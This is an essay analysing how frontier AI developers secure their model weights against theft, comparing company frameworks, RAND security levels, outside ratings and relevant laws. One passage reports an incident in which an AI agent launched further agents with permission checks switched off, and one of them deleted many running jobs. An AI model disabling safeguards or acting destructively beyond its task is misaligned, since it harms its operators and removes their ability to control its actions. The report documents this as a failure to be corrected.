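The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of them needs stronger security controls. OpenAI has applied the High standard for biology since it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. At the "Critical" level, the framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. The framework describes the High standard mostly through controls, such as managing access and building several layers of defense, so outsiders can't easily tell which attackers a model at that level should withstand.

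Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 refers directly to RAND's levels. It recommends security generally in line with SL2 for models that give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate AI research. For a model that helps with biological weapons, this is less than Anthropic promises, since SL2 is not meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. Google DeepMind says that its adoption of these measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

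xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, stated its aim in a single phrase in August 2025. Its security should prevent a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. States are out of scope by implication.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 says that if a model reached the highest risk category, the company would stop developing it and restrict access to a few experts. Meta would also protect the model from theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable".

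| Developer | What triggers stronger security | Attackers in scope | Attackers left out | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July and August 2026) | Help with chemical or biological weapons; automated research | Criminals, hacktivists, corporate spies | Sophisticated insiders; states with new zero-day chains | In 2025, little effect on the risk; in 2026, no developer can stop them yet |
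| OpenAI (April 2025) | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or self-improvement | Described mostly through controls | Not clearly stated | None |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Help with weapons or cyberattacks; faster or automated research | Those that SL2, SL3 or SL4 should stop | Those above the chosen level | Depends partly on what other developers do |
| xAI (August 2025) | Applies to critical model information generally | Motivated non-state actors | States, by implication | None |
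| Meta (February 2025) | Highest category of risk | Not clearly stated | Not clearly stated | Limits of technology and commercial practicality |

### Harm, feasibility and cost

None of these companies argues that stealing the weights would cost a state more than the weights are worth. Designers of consumer devices used this kind of argument to exclude funded organizations from the attackers they defended against.

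Anthropic's 2025 reasoning comes closest to the cost-versus-asset rule. Both depend on what the attacker would gain, but Anthropic counts only the ability to cause a catastrophe. A state that already has biologists may gain little from a model that helps beginners, so on this view the state can stay out of scope. The same state may still want the model for its companies, hackers or AI research, so excluding it does not mean it is unlikely to attack. Even if the theft did not lead to a biological attack, the developer could lose its most valuable asset.

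The August 2026 explanation is about feasibility. Like IBM, Anthropic openly names attackers that its product need not resist. IBM could present that exclusion as a finished requirement for an office adapter card. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic says it is investing heavily to close the gap, so its exclusion describes a shortfall it wants to correct.

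The policies consider the defender's cost, not the attacker's. Meta refers to it directly with the phrase "commercially practicable", while Anthropic and Google DeepMind worry about competitors who spend less on security. "Infeasible" and "too expensive" also overlap more than the developers acknowledge. A developer could disconnect its weights from the internet tomorrow if it were willing to give up its customers, but no company can yet resist a capable state while serving millions of people and releasing a new model every few months.

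Anthropic expects the gap to become harder to close. According to the blog post, the August report gives three reasons. The company is adding computers at several providers whose security varies. Models are improving faster than defenses. And stealing the weights becomes more attractive as Anthropic checks its customers more carefully and makes distillation harder. The third reason follows from the substitution ceiling. If a developer blocks distillation without improving the security of its weights, attackers may try to steal the weights instead.

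### The ratings of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that outside reviews had rated both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. According to Faisal, the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter.

Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the US National Security Council and has examined how both companies protect themselves, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She said this was far short of what a company needs against a state as capable as China. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the companies' spending on security did not match their warnings about AI. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes her as saying that they "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

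Anthropic disputed the story's description of the assessments and said RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Reuters could not independently verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

The objection about access is serious. An outside assessor can study published policies, past incidents and what employees say, but can't check whether two people really must approve every copy of the weights or whether a monitoring team would notice a slow transfer. However, missing information can make a rating too generous or too harsh, and the objection doesn't establish which happened here. The phrase "at or just below" also doesn't distinguish the two companies. RAND's experts disagreed about what some of the measures achieve, so a difference of half a level is probably within the margin of error.

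Anthropic and its critics agree on the main point, that the company has not reached SL4. No inspection is needed to establish this, because Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not cover states with new zero-day chains. The standard also excludes sophisticated insiders, which makes the rating "just below SL3" plausible. RAND designed SL3 to stop insiders as well as criminal syndicates, so Anthropic could meet ASL-3 in full and still fall slightly short of SL3. OpenAI has made no comparable admission against which to test its rating.

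*Closing the AI Security Gap* had made a similar estimate in June, putting the security of frontier companies at broadly SL3. It also cited a 2023 incident in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about the company's technology.

In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI with the help of Claude. SL3 is meant to stop a much larger team of ten professionals. But breaking into a company is only a first step toward stealing its weights, so OpenAI's inner defenses might still have held.

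The August report describes a failure at Anthropic that bears on the insider problem. The company did not log one employee's use of AI. That employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many running jobs. Anthropic found out because of the damage, which an agent or employee quietly copying a file would not have caused. According to the blog post, new controls would very likely have blocked the agents, but monitoring still doesn't cover everyone who uses the sensitive computers.

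The April incident, in which contractors reached Mythos Preview without permission, turned out somewhat better. Anthropic was slow to detect the access, which lasted about two weeks, but ended it within 90 minutes of learning of it. Nobody reached the weights.

The rating became public in the same week that the NSA warned, on December 2, that unpublished discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to systems that encrypt data. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) notes that American authorities did not consider the threat immediate or widespread. Still, the discoveries increased the possible loss from a theft, because a spy who got into one of these companies might now find a way to read other countries' secrets as well as a valuable model.

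AI companies are preparing for state spies. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. Rosen thinks companies also need the government to share its classified threat assessments and its specialists. Rosen says that to stop a state, companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees near sensitive information. These measures could slow the development of new models.

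### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for each model and the physical equipment it runs on. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet this duty. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

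Under the code, each company must write a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do. The code thus requires a written decision of the kind IBM made voluntarily in 1991, but leaves much of the choice of attackers to the company. A developer might claim that it doesn't expect a state to attack, but that claim would be hard to defend if it recruits former CIA staff to resist foreign espionage.

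A model is exempt from the code's security commitment if it is less capable than some model that anyone can download. This follows the same logic as the substitution ceiling. Based on the benchmark scores Raschka compared, a leading model might become exempt within a few months of its release. But an average score can hide a dangerous specialty, such as knowledge of pathogens.

The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and scheduled enforcement to begin in August 2026. Three percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue, based on its reported revenue for the first quarter of 2026, would be about $580 million. A fine that size could affect a company's decision about a security program that costs $100 million a year.

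California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft. The law sets no minimum security level, but violations, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework, carry penalties of up to $1 million each. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to promise less.

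In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal law that would require companies to test their models for four kinds of risk and publish a summary, along with a safety framework and, at least every six months, a risk report. Anthropic says that transparency alone is not enough for advanced AI, and that complying with the federal rules should not shield a company from lawsuits under state law. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, takes a milder approach. Its testimony, *The AI Security Landscape*, calls for stronger partnerships and more information sharing between companies and government.

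### Rules for reactors, chemicals and medical records

RAND has also studied compliance in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries. American rules for these industries differ greatly in how they treat cost and attackers.

Nuclear power has the strictest rules. The NRC describes the attackers that a plant must withstand and, at least once every three years, tests each plant's guards with a mock attack by a trained team. But under a rule from the 1960s, a reactor's owner doesn't have to build in protection against an attack by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government, because defending the country against other states is the government's job. If responsibility for AI security were divided the same way, developers would stop criminals, terrorists and insiders, and the government would deal with foreign intelligence services. This division is harder to maintain for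 weights, because a foreign service can steal them from abroad through the developer's own network without having to get past the military.

The rules for chemical plants sorted sites into four tiers by risk and set security goals for each tier. The government could reject a plan that failed to meet the goals, but it could not require a particular fence, camera or lock. This approach suits a field where methods change quickly. In July 2023, however, Congress let the program's legal authority expire, and inspectors could no longer enforce the rules. An AI developer deciding whether to spend years and billions on secure buildings would have to consider whether the rule requiring them would still be in force when they were finished.

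Health care has the most flexible rules of the three. The law lets hospitals and insurers consider the cost of security measures, along with the likelihood and seriousness of the risks, when deciding how to protect electronic medical records, which is close to the principle of adequate protection. In February 2024, criminals broke into Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical payments, through a remote login that required only a password, and took data on about 190 million people. The company had been subject to the rules for years, and a second login step is among the cheapest defenses.

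### Should a level be mandatory?

The main argument for a legal minimum is that developers don't bear most of the harm a theft could cause, and those who spend more than their rivals are at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic accepts both points in its policy. It thinks third parties should probably decide which developers must make a case for their systems' safety, and whether that case is good enough. This would spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. A rule that binds every developer is the obvious response when a company says publicly that it would do more if everyone had to.

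A mandate would also mean that developers, who pay for the security, no longer decide which attackers it must cover. At present, a developer can exclude sophisticated insiders from a standard eight days before it takes effect. The developer may have good reasons, but it does not need approval from anyone outside the company.

Opponents also have strong arguments. No developer can currently meet SL4, so a law requiring it immediately would either stop the most advanced work or encourage companies to interpret the level loosely. Gekker and colleagues estimate that SL4 would take two to three years, which suggests setting a later deadline and providing public money. Requiring SL3 would be easier to justify, because the leading companies seem to be near it and the attackers it covers include criminals who might sell or publish a dangerous model.

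A national rule also covers only some developers. An American law would not affect Moonshot, which publishes its weights and whose best model trails the leading closed models by a few months. If security measures slowed American companies by the same few months, the companies might lose the lead those measures were meant to protect. This objection is strongest for general ability and weaker for a specific danger, such as knowledge of biological weapons, that developers of open-weight models have left out or not yet reached.

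Fixed lists of security measures also become outdated. Anthropic stopped defining future safety levels by lists of controls because it found them too rigid, and the chemical rules avoided such lists for similar reasons. A law could instead specify the kind of attacker a company must be able to stop and let the company choose how. Someone would then have to test the defenses by trying to break in, as the NRC does at nuclear plants.

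Such a test requires access, which RAND reportedly lacked. A law could give inspectors that access, which would settle disputes like the one in December. But the inspectors' reports would detail how to steal from every major AI company in the country, so foreign intelligence services would have good reason to recruit the inspectors or break into their offices. The agency holding those reports would need security at least as strong as the level it enforced.
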